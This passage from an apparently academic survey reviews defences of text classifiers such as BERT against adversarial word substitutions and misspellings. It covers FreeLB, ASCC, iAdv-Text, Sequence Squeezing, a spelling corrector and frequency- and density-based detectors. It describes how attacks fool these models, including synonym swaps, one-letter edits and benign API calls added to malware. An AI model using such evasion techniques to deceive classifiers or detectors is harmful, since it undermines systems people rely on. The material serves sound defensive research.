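$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \leq \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right), \qquad g(\delta_t) = \nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big).$$

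Here $X$ holds the embeddings of the text, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step leaves the ball of radius $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ moves the perturbation back to its surface. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the length of the whole perturbation taken as one vector, so $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation of all the words together.

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is expensive for a model the size of BERT. Standard PGD training uses these passes only to find the final perturbation. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start from the observation that a backward pass can deliver the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. An earlier method, FreeAT, uses it to update the parameters after every step. The trouble is that each perturbation then belongs to a slightly older version of the model.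 FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", collects the gradients and updates once:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$ and set the running total $g_0$ to zero.
2. Run the model on $X + \delta_{t-1}$ and compute the gradients for the parameters and for the perturbation.
3. Add the parameter gradient, divided by $K$, to the total: $g_t = g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}), y)$.
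4. Move the perturbation uphill by $\alpha$ and project it onto the ball.
5. After $K$ rounds, update the parameters with the total: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_K$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.

In a small example, one word has a two-number embedding, with $K=3$, $\epsilon = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The random start is $\delta_0 = (0, 0.2)$. If the loss gradient there is $(3, 0)$, the perturbation moves 0.6 to the right, to $\delta_1 = (0.6, 0.2)$, which is still inside the ball. If the next gradient is $(0, 2)$, it moves 0.6 upwards to $(0.6, 0.8)$. That point has length 1, so projection shrinks it to $\delta_2 = (0.48, 0.64)$. If the gradients for one parameter at these three points are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.06. Standard PGD training would have used only the gradient at its last point. FreeLB also computes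 a $\delta_3$ in the final round but does not use it in the update.

The procedure approximately minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\,\max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the perturbations that lie within $\alpha t$ of the random start and within $\epsilon$ of zero. The model thus trains on a mixture of weak and strong perturbations, as if each batch were $K$ times larger.

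Dropout complicates this in BERT-like models because it switches off random parts of the network during training. If those parts change between steps, each step attacks a different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off for all $K$ steps. This raised the median score from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical.

Zhu and colleagues also aim to improve accuracy on clean text, and say they set aside the security uses of adversarial training. In September 2019, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble of seven models for each task. Repeated runs with single models are more informative. Over five such runs on development data, RoBERTa-large's median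 score rose from 85.6 to 88.1 on RTE, a small textual-entailment task, and from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.7.

The FreeLB paper measures robustness only in embedding space. For each correctly classified text, it uses 2,000 steps of PGD to find how much the loss can rise near the original embeddings. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On CoLA, PGD training made the model far more sensitive, raising the median from 0.0006 with ordinary training to 0.0128, while FreeLB lowered it to 0.00014. FreeLB's averaging over several points seems to have avoided the problem PGD training had on CoLA.

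FreeLB perturbs word embeddings without rewriting any sentences. Zhu and colleagues argue that their adversary is "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, since it can make changes to embeddings that no choice of words would produce. It can move embeddings in more directions, but only within a ball around the originals, so it cannot reach a synonym whose embedding lies outside that ball, even though a text attacker could use that synonym.

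*TAVAT* (2020), which introduces a related method with separate perturbations for individual tokens, classes FreeLB as "virtual adversarial training" because its perturbed samples correspond to no real words. Miyato and colleagues use "virtual" to mean that the label is missing, so FreeLB, which uses the label, isn't virtual in their sense.

### ASCC: the worst mixture of synonyms

Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), developed by Dong and colleagues, does target word-substitution attacks. It searches for perturbations in the convex hull of each word's synonyms instead of in a ball.

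The usual way to stay inside a region is projection, as in FreeLB. For a hull this would mean working out its corners again whenever the embeddings change, which happens throughout training. ASCC avoids the problem by searching over the weights of the mixture. If word $x_i$ has $T$ permitted substitutes, itself included, the perturbed embedding is

$$\hat v(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\, v(S(x_i)_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(\hat w_{ik})}.$$

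The $\hat w_{ij}$ can take any value, and the formula turns them into positive weights that add up to one, so the search can follow the gradient without leaving the hull.

To discourage points that match no word, ASCC adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights,

$$\mathcal{H}(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} \log w_{ij},$$

which is zero when one substitute has all the weight and largest when all have the same. Take "totally" at (0, 0), "fully" at (3, 0) and "utterly" at (0, 1), as in the earlier example of a hull. Equal weights give the point (1, 0.33), which is near none of the three words except perhaps "totally", and an entropy of 1.10. If the search sets $\hat w$ to (0, 2.89, 0), the weights become 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The point is then (2.7, 0.05), close to "fully", and the entropy is 0.39. The penalty favours the second point unless the first does much more damage.

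The complete training objective for a text of $L$ words is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\hat w}\; -\log p(y \mid v(x)) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathcal{H}(w_i) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid v(x))\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat v(x))\big)\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the embeddings and $\theta$ for the rest of the model. The constants $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 4$ set the weight of the two extra terms, and $\alpha$ no longer means a step size. For each batch, ten steps of gradient search look for the worst $\hat w$, and then one update changes the model.

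The first term depends only on the unaltered text, so the search can raise only the divergence between the model's predictions on the original and on the mixture. The perturbation is therefore chosen without using the label. In this respect ASCC is virtual adversarial training within a hull, although the first term of the loss still needs the label.

Training with ASCC also updates more word vectors than training with the ball. In Miyato and colleagues' method, the perturbation is a constant added to the embedding, so an update changes only the vectors of words in the text. In ASCC, the perturbed vector is a mixture of synonyms' vectors, and an update changes all of them in proportion to their weights. To test how much this matters, Dong and colleagues froze the word vectors from an ASCC-trained model and trained a new recurrent network on them in the ordinary way. It kept 73.4% accuracy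 under attack, against 7.9% for the same network with standard GloVe vectors. Much of the robustness therefore lies in the word vectors rather than the layers above them.

### How far the robustness extends

Dong and colleagues tested their models with two substitution attacks. The Genetic attack evolves a population of 60 altered texts over 40 rounds. PWWS ranks words by their influence on the prediction and replaces them greedily. The figures below are percentages for a recurrent network on IMDB, with accuracy under attack measured on 1,000 test reviews.

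| Training | Clean accuracy | Under Genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, norm ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Interval bound propagation, box around the synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| ASCC, convex hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

Training in a ball gives some protection against actual word changes, despite Miyato and colleagues' disclaimer, but far less than ASCC. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region's shape. Dong and colleagues tried only radii between 0.1 and 1, and Li and colleagues later made FreeLB much more effective by enlarging its ball. The box model also differs in its training, because it minimises an upper bound on the loss, which allows it to provide certificates.

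The sparsity penalty helps, mostly against PWWS. Under that attack, a convolutional network scored 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with $\alpha = 10$. Under the Genetic attack the gain was smaller, from 75.1% to 78.2%. Raising $\alpha$ to 15 further improved the score under PWWS but lowered it under the Genetic attack. Dong and colleagues explain that too much emphasis on sparsity keeps the search from finding strong perturbations.

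In these tests the attacker drew on the same substitution sets as the defender. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report results for a similar setting and for a less favourable one. With each word's eight nearest neighbours as the perturbation setting, ASCC scores between 74.0% and 76.8% on IMDB under three attacks, for both a convolutional and a recurrent network. For BERT they used TextFooler with its default settings, and the picture is different:

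| BERT on IMDB | Clean accuracy (%) | Under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| MixADA (data augmentation) | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.0 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 |

ASCC is now no better than augmentation and does worse than FreeLB, which was never meant as a defence. The drop may have several causes, because both the network and the attack have changed. A likely one is that TextFooler can choose substitutes outside the lists ASCC trained on, whereas FreeLB doesn't use such lists. FreeLB also raises clean accuracy slightly, as intended, while ASCC lowers it by more than four points.

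Bouri and Saoud's own method, which penalises the model's sensitivity to its input and generates no adversarial examples, scores 90.6% in the same comparison. In their introduction they also claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" for it on IMDB, but in their results they list that figure as accuracy under a single attack, so it should count as empirical evidence.

The usual complaint about adversarial training is how much computation it takes. Dong and colleagues needed only about two hours on one graphics card to train the recurrent network on IMDB, but that model is small. Bouri and Saoud acknowledge that ASCC speeds up the search for adversarial examples but still call such training much slower than ordinary training. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) repeat the point in *S-GBT*. Both papers promote an alternative, but Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge the extra computation.

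### Where ASCC belongs

Goyal and colleagues place ASCC under adversarial training as regularisation because it uses a regularisation term to introduce perturbations. The placement is right, but the reason is doubtful. The entropy penalty has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters, as Dong and colleagues point out, so it influences only the choice of perturbation. The divergence term regularises the model by penalising it for changing its prediction. By the same reasoning, ASCC could also go under virtual adversarial training, where Goyal and colleagues do not list it. They put DNE, which also uses a convex hull of synonyms, under perturbation identification, whereas Bouri and Saoud, like Li and colleagues, group ASCC and DNE together as region-based adversarial training.

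In the PuRe paper, Wang and colleagues cite "Dong et al., 2021" under adversarial training, perturbation control and certification. The citation most likely refers to ASCC, since Bouri and Saoud use the same citation for ASCC and the passage on perturbation control concerns synonyms. ASCC clearly belongs under adversarial training, and under its "implicit" subdivision, because it creates its perturbations in embedding space during training.

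ASCC's mechanism does not support certification, because ten steps of gradient search may miss a harmful point. Dong and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certificates. ASCC does define a region around the input, which may explain the citation. Interval bound propagation, by contrast, bounds the model's output over a whole box around the same synonyms.

ASCC only partly fits the category of perturbation control. Wang and colleagues cite it among defences that replace input words with synonyms to neutralise an attack, but ASCC does not do this. After training, the classifier receives a submitted review exactly as written, with no detection or correction beforehand. The case for including it rests on training, where the hull and the entropy penalty steer each perturbation towards real words. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) pursues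 a similar aim by restricting the direction of the perturbation.

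## Perturbation direction control: iAdv-Text

Miyato and colleagues' adversarial step ends at a vector that matches no word, so nobody can tell which change of wording it represents. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues address this problem in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*. Attacks that edit words produce readable examples, but Sato and colleagues consider them rather ad hoc because they depend on human knowledge, dictionaries or compute-heavy searches. A gradient step takes much less computation, since training computes gradients anyway. Their method, iAdv-Text (the paper spells it iAdvT-Text, with "i" for "interpretable"), keeps the gradient step but moves each embedding only along directions that lead to other words.

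### From a gradient to weights on words

Let $w$ be the embedding of a word in the text and $w_k$ the embedding of another word in the vocabulary. The direction from one to the other is

$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|_2},$$

which has length one however far apart the two words are. The perturbation is a weighted sum of such directions:

$$r(\alpha) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k .$$

The aim is to find the weights that raise the loss $L$ most while the vector of weights stays within length $\epsilon$. Solving this exactly is too hard, so iAdv-Text takes a single gradient step, as Miyato and colleagues do, but computes the gradient for the weights:

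$$\alpha = \epsilon\,\frac{g_\alpha}{\|g_\alpha\|_2}, \qquad (g_\alpha)_k = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = d_k \cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_w L .$$

The middle equation follows from the chain rule. A small increase in $\alpha_k$ moves the embedding by the same amount along $d_k$, which raises the loss by that amount times $d_k \cdot g$. A word gets a large weight if the direction to it is nearly parallel to the gradient. In a text of several words, $\epsilon$ limits the weights of all the words together.

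Take the word "better" in a positive review, and suppose that its embedding is (0, 0), with "nicer" at (2, 0) and "worse" at (4, −3). The directions to these neighbours are (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). If the loss gradient is (3, −4), which has length 5, the unrestricted step is $\epsilon(0.6, -0.8)$. For iAdv-Text, the dot product with the gradient is 3 for "nicer" and 4.8 for "worse". Dividing by the length of (3, 4.8), which is 5.66, gives weights of $0.53\epsilon$ and $0.85\epsilon$, so

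$$r \approx 0.53\epsilon\,(1, 0) + 0.85\epsilon\,(0.8, -0.6) \approx \epsilon\,(1.21, -0.51).$$

The unrestricted step points 53 degrees below the horizontal axis, beyond the directions of both words. The restricted step points 23 degrees below the axis, between "nicer" at 0 degrees and "worse" at 37 degrees below. The word with the largest weight gives the interpretation of the perturbation, which here amounts to replacing "better" with "worse".

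The restricted step is also longer, at $1.31\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ limits the weights rather than the perturbation and the two directions partly overlap. To a first approximation, it raises the loss by $5.66\epsilon$, compared with $5\epsilon$ for the unrestricted step. At equal length, it would raise the loss by only 86% as much, because it does not point along the gradient.

The perturbed embedding still matches no word. The formula ignores the distance to each neighbour, so a step towards "worse" can stop short of that word or overshoot it. Weights can also be negative. A neighbour in the direction (−1, 0) has a dot product of −3 with the gradient, so the perturbation moves away from it. The word a person reads off the perturbation therefore simplifies what the model trained on.

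Summing over the whole vocabulary would be slow because it needs a direction between every pair of words. Sato and colleagues therefore use only each word's ten nearest neighbours, which they choose again in every iteration. They introduce this limit to save computation, but the restriction on direction also depends on it. Their text classifiers use 256-dimensional embeddings, so 256 independent directions can produce any perturbation, while ten directions span at most ten dimensions.

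Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed embeddings, weighted equally. A second version, iVAT-Text, applies the same restriction to virtual adversarial training, so it can use unlabelled text.

### Error rates with and without the restriction

Sato and colleagues tested their methods on five text classification datasets: film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), product reviews (Elec), news stories (RCV1) and encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia). Each classifier was a recurrent network. The table gives percentage error rates on unaltered test texts.

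| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.05 | 6.24 | 12.01 | 17.36 | 0.94 |
| Adversarial, unrestricted | 6.12 | 5.94 | 10.93 | 15.84 | 0.92 |
| iAdv-Text | 6.08 | 5.58 | 10.07 | 14.24 | 0.99 |
| Virtual adversarial, unrestricted | 5.69 | 5.66 | 11.80 | 14.26 | 0.91 |
| iVAT-Text | 5.66 | 5.18 | 11.68 | 14.12 | 0.93 |

Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to reduce accuracy somewhat and were surprised that it mostly helped, though the size of the benefit varied a lot. On IMDB, iAdv-Text correctly classified ten more reviews out of 25,000 than the unrestricted method, which could easily be chance. On RCV1, the difference was about 430 texts out of 49,838. DBpedia was the exception, with iAdv-Text making about 35 more errors than ordinary training out of 70,000 texts.

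The iAdv-Text experiments also included training a network to find grammatical errors in English sentences. Performance was measured by $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. iAdv-Text scored 42.26, the unrestricted method 42.28 and ordinary training 39.21, so the restriction made practically no difference to the score.

Sato and colleagues suggest that the directions to real words contain information that helps a model generalise. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. They set $\epsilon$ to 15 for their own methods and to 5 for the unrestricted ones, and $\epsilon$ limits a different quantity in each case. The restricted perturbations were probably larger, which may explain some of the improvement.

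Two simpler variants tested on IMDB also suggest that moving towards a real word is not enough. Moving towards randomly chosen near neighbours gave an error rate of 6.69%, hardly better than the 6.74% from random noise. Moving only in the single best direction gave 6.64%, less than half of iAdv-Text's improvement over ordinary training. This second variant is the easiest to interpret because each perturbation points at one word. Mixing directions seems to matter, although it makes the perturbation harder to interpret.

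### What the perturbations look like

In one positive review, iAdv-Text's strongest perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". In a sentence by a learner of English, it pointed from the wrongly used "practise" to the correct word, "play". Sato and colleagues interpreted the unrestricted perturbations by finding the word whose direction was closest to each one. For the same two sentences, this gave a change from the end-of-sentence marker to "Analyze" and one from "practise" to "UNFORTUNETELY".

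These readable perturbations show that training can use the wrong label. Replacing "better" with "worse" may well turn a positive review into a negative one, and replacing "practise" with "play" removes the error that the model is supposed to find, but training keeps the original label in both cases. The formula does not prevent this, because the neighbours are the nearest embeddings, and antonyms often have similar embeddings. Three years later, *Virtual Data Augmentation* (2021) still described it as hard to keep gradient-based perturbations close to the original sentence's meaning.

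The perturbations can also be used to attack a model. Sato and colleagues found the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the word that the perturbation pointed to most strongly. In a scathing film review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" turned the prediction from negative to positive. The grammar model detected the error in "thank you for having choose such good places", but not after "choosing" replaced "choose", although the sentence was still wrong. Sato and colleagues report that unrestricted perturbations hardly ever yield such examples, but they give no success rate for either method.

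Perturbations are also hard to interpret when every embedding in a sentence shifts a little, because the result amounts to a rewrite of the whole sentence. Barham and Feizi (2019) address this problem in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*. Their method also projects perturbations onto directions to nearby words, but it then discards shifts smaller than a set threshold. Only a few words per sentence change, which makes the result easier to check.

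Sato and colleagues show individual texts that fool their trained models but do not measure accuracy under attack, which is the main gap in the evidence for iAdv-Text as a defence. Their experiments provide evidence that iAdv-Text is a good regulariser and a useful way to inspect a classifier, but clean error rates cannot show whether it makes the classifier harder to fool.

### The bag-of-words method and its three listings

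Goyal and colleagues list two other methods under direction control. One comes from Zhang, Chen and Chen's *Deep Learning Based Robust Text Classification Method via Virtual Adversarial Training*. It predicts a direction for the perturbation using embeddings from a continuous bag-of-words model, which learns to predict a word from the words around it. A constraint on that direction is meant to preserve the sentence's meaning.

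Goyal and colleagues also list this method under data augmentation and virtual adversarial training. The three listings reflect different properties of the method, which generates adversarial examples for training, has a version that needs no labels, and limits the directions in which embeddings may move. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues would also support listing the method under regularisation, because it describes adversarial training as a way to regularise the classifier. The categories overlap here because one training procedure can have all of these properties.

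### Sequence Squeezing

The remaining method, Sequence Squeezing, protects malware classifiers. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that read the sequence of API calls a program makes, which are its requests to the operating system. An attacker adds harmless calls to the sequence so that the malware looks benign. The defence works as follows:

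1. Compute an embedding for each of the 314 types of call, so that calls with similar functions lie close together.
2. Merge the two closest embeddings into their weighted average, and repeat until only 157 groups remain.
3. Represent each group by the original call nearest to its average. HttpSendRequestW, for instance, becomes HttpSendRequestA, a variant that malware uses more often.
4. Run the unchanged classifier on the original sequence and on the squeezed one. If the two scores differ by more than 0.18, the largest difference on the training data, flag the program as adversarial.

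The method of Rosenberg and colleagues adapts feature squeezing, which detects altered images by comparing a model's outputs on an image before and after reducing its colour depth or blurring it. Their method also performs detection at classification time. Goyal and colleagues write that the squeezed embedding is "added to the training data", but Rosenberg and colleagues do not retrain the classifier.

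Unlike Sato and colleagues, Rosenberg and colleagues tested their defence against attacks. The abstract of *Sequence Squeezing* (2021), the version that Goyal and colleagues cite, reports that the defence cut the attacks' effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. The detailed 2019 results are more mixed. The figures below show the percentage of adversarial sequences that the system either flagged or classified as malicious.

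| Defence | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Adaptive white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Squeezing | 87.0 | 48.6 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training | 48.3 | 12.4 | 11.2 |

The adaptive attacker knows about the squeezing and adds only calls that survive it. About 61% of the altered malware then gets through, although no other defence in the study did better against an adaptive attack. Accuracy on unaltered programs fell by one point, from 91.8% to 90.8%. These results are for a vocabulary of a few hundred calls, and Rosenberg and colleagues left tests on language to future work. Merging words is probably riskier, because a group containing both "better" and "worse" would erase the information that a review classifier needs.

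### Whether direction control should be a separate category

One reason to keep the category is that the restriction gives a developer a list of the word changes that most raise the model's loss, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't. Someone who wants to inspect a classifier would have trouble finding methods with this property among some fifty entries on adversarial training. The restriction also seems to affect accuracy, and Li and colleagues give training on the convex hull of synonyms its own group for a similar reason.

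iAdv-Text fits the robust objective and changes only the region searched. Unrestricted training looks for the worst point in a ball, ASCC searches a hull, and iAdv-Text searches an ellipsoid for each word, stretched along the directions in which many neighbours lie. This difference is a good reason for a subdivision within adversarial training, which could also include ASCC and the method of Barham and Feizi, but a weak reason to group iAdv-Text with spelling correctors. iAdv-Text perturbs embeddings only during training, so a developer who looks under perturbation control for a way to screen submitted comments could not use it for that.

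Goyal and colleagues themselves provide some support for this alternative. They recommend "interpretable adversarial training" for future work because current adversarial training reveals little about the examples it uses. Interpretability is the aim of iAdv-Text, and here they describe it as an improvement to adversarial training. Barham and Feizi's title is nearly the same phrase, and they call their own restriction a "directional regularization constraint".

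The survey's definition of direction control, which refers to altering perturbations "towards the cleaner text input", has also caused some confusion. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used similar wording in 2025 to describe perturbation control. In iAdv-Text, the perturbation moves away from the clean text, towards neighbouring words that raise the loss. The phrase suits Sequence Squeezing a little better, because squeezing can undo an attacker's choice of an unusual call. By the survey's own definitions, though, Sequence Squeezing belongs under perturbation identification because it flags altered inputs. Moving it there would leave direction control with two methods, both forms of adversarial training.

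## Finding and correcting altered words: a spelling corrector and a frequency detector

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for altered words in advance. Correctors and detectors work on each text as it arrives, and many leave the classifier unchanged. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a separate network in front of the classifier to restore misspelt words. Such a corrector can serve several classifiers and learn from unlabelled text.

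The attacker in their experiments may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. The first and last letters stay fixed, as do very common words and words of fewer than four letters. In the film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" turned the prediction from positive to negative. People still recognised the original sentiment in 48 of 50 edited reviews that had fooled the classifier.

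### Recognising the intended word

The corrector is a semi-character recurrent network, a design by Sakaguchi and colleagues. It represents each word in three parts:

1. the first letter,
2. the last letter,
3. a count of each letter in between, without their order.

The collection contains 66 different characters, so each of a word's three parts has 66 numbers and the whole word has 198. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same 198 numbers, so swapping inner letters doesn't change the network's input. Dropping or adding a letter changes one count by one. The network processes the sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position, so it can use the context as well as the letters. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews whose words they had misspelt automatically.

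The network can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary or a marker for "unknown". Rare words often produce the marker, and Pruthi and colleagues tested three ways to back off when this happens:

- Pass-through hands the word to the classifier as written, including any misspelling.
- Neutral back-off replaces it with a word such as "a", which says nothing about the label.
- Background back-off asks a second network, which learned about 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews.

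The table shows how well each version protects a BERT sentiment classifier. The word error rate is the percentage of words the corrector gets wrong when nearly every longer word is randomly misspelled. The other columns give accuracy in per cent. After the Deadline is an ordinary open-source spelling checker.

| Defence | Word error rate | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
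| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Data augmentation | – | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Corrector, pass-through | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Corrector, background | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Corrector, neutral | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

A single well-chosen edit per review halves BERT's accuracy, and the best corrector brings it back to 75.0%. Adversarial training recovers barely one point, even though Pruthi and colleagues kept generating new adversarial examples against the updated model until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. They found that the trained models did not handle misspellings of words that had not been attacked during training. A corrector's training signal is more direct, because its target is the correct spelling of every word rather than just the sentiment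 of the whole review.

The one-edit figures are unusually reliable for an empirical defence. The attack tries every permitted edit until one changes the prediction, so if it fails, no permitted single edit would succeed. The two-edit search keeps the most damaging first edit and then looks for a second, so it may miss the worst pair.

### Why the more accurate corrector is less robust

The background version makes the fewest mistakes, yet the neutral version protects BERT better. In a recurrent classifier that reads whole words, background back-off does worst of the three, with 59.6% accuracy after one edit against 63.2% for both of the others. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the corrector's sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can force on the classifier. For a corrector $W$ and $n$ altered versions $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ of a sentence $s$, it is

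$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

Here $V$ converts the corrected sentence into the classifier's input format, and $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. Sensitivity is therefore a share of the attacker's options.

If "downbeat" is missing from the corrector's vocabulary, swapping two neighbouring inner letters can produce five misspellings that the corrector represents identically, so it outputs "unknown" each time. With neutral back-off, the classifier receives "a" in every case, and the sensitivity is 1/5, or 20%. With pass-through, BERT receives five different misspellings and splits each into different fragments, so the sensitivity is 5/5, or 100%. A classifier with a fixed list of whole words would treat the five misspellings alike, so its sensitivity with pass-through would be 20%.

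BERT is an easy target without a corrector because it breaks nearly every misspelling into a different sequence of fragments, which gives the attacker many more inputs to try. Against a whole-word model, a misspelling can do little more than hide a word.

When the corrector is placed in front of BERT and all four kinds of edit are mixed, its sensitivity is 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with background back-off and 11.3% with neutral back-off, which matches the order of their robustness. In front of the whole-word classifier, background back-off has the highest sensitivity. A network that always predicts a real word will be right more often than one that sometimes predicts none, but its wrong predictions give an attacker different words to choose from.

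Sensitivity is hard to compare across kinds of edit because it can never fall below $1/n$. Neutral back-off has a sensitivity of 17.5% for swaps and only 0.8% for added letters, mostly because there are far more ways to add a letter. Added letters still do more harm. With neutral back-off, BERT's accuracy is 88.3% after a swap, the same as on clean text, but falls to 78.0% after one added letter.

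Neutral back-off for unknown words has a drawback too. It lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, partly because it replaced correctly spelt names. That test used only 200 examples. SEM and RobEn reduce sensitivity differently, by giving all variants of a word one fixed code.

### Replacing rare words to see what happens

A spelling corrector cannot catch an attack that replaces "smart" with "impertinent", since both are correctly spelt. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that such substitutes tend to be rare. When PWWS attacked IMDB reviews, its substitutes were typically about twelve times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. Randomly chosen synonyms are also much rarer than the originals, so the pattern seems to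 come from the synonym lists rather than from how the attack chooses among them.

Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), uses this pattern. Let $\phi(x)$ be the logarithm of the word $x$'s frequency in the training data, $f(X)_y$ the classifier's confidence in label $y$ for text $X$, and $S(x)$ a list of words similar to $x$, taken from a thesaurus and from nearby embeddings.

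1. Classify the text $X$ and note the predicted label $y$.
2. Pick out every word with $\phi(x) < \delta$, where $\delta$ is a threshold for rarity.
3. Replace each of these words with the most frequent word in $S(x)$, if that word is more frequent than the original.
4. Classify the new text $X'$, and flag the input as adversarial if
$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma.$$

In an example from Mozes and colleagues, a RoBERTa classifier labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS found both rare words and happened to replace them with the originals, which reduced confidence in "negative" to 0.1%. The drop of 0.562 is far above a threshold of, say, $\gamma = 0.05$. A genuine review containing "odoriferous" is not automatically flagged, because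 the replacement must also lower the confidence by more than the threshold.

Mozes and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of clean validation texts. They report the $F_1$ score, which combines precision, the share of flagged texts that were attacked, with recall, the share of attacked texts that were flagged. On IMDB with PWWS, FGWS flagged 76.4% of attacked reviews and 9.3% of clean ones. Because the test sets contained equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, its precision was 76.4/(76.4 + 9.3), or 89.1%, and its $F_1$ score was 82.3%.

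| Attack on RoBERTa | $F_1$ on IMDB (%) | $F_1$ on SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 86.6 | 71.0 |
| Most damaging synonym for randomly chosen words | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| Genetic | 85.4 | 67.7 |
| PWWS | 82.3 | 74.2 |

SST-2 consists of short film reviews, which give the detector fewer words to work with. The 91.4% reported in the abstract comes from the attack that Mozes and colleagues had also used to tune $\delta$, so the scores for Genetic and PWWS are better guides to performance against an unfamiliar attack. FGWS mostly did better than DISP, an earlier method that uses one BERT model to find altered words and another to restore them. However, DISP can also handle misspellings, while FGWS is meant only for word substitutions.

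The substitutions also recover much of the accuracy lost to attacks. PWWS had cut RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 41.0%, and replacing words in the attacked texts raised it to 75.4%. Applying the same replacement to every clean review lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

### Looking for texts in unusual places

In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of an attack inside the classifier. Before BERT assigns a label, it summarises the whole text in 768 numbers, called features. The features of clean texts with the same label form a cluster. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered text near the boundary between labels and often outside the cluster.

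Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), describes the cluster for each label $k$ by a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how the features spread and vary together. The density at a point $z$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right).$$

RDE flags a text if the density under its predicted label is too low. Suppose the cluster has two uncorrelated features, with mean (2, 0) and variances of 1 and 0.25. For a clean text at (2.5, 0.2), the product in the exponent is $0.25/1 + 0.04/0.25 = 0.41$. For an altered text at (0.5, 1), it is $2.25/1 + 1/0.25 = 6.25$. The density at the altered text is about nineteen times lower.

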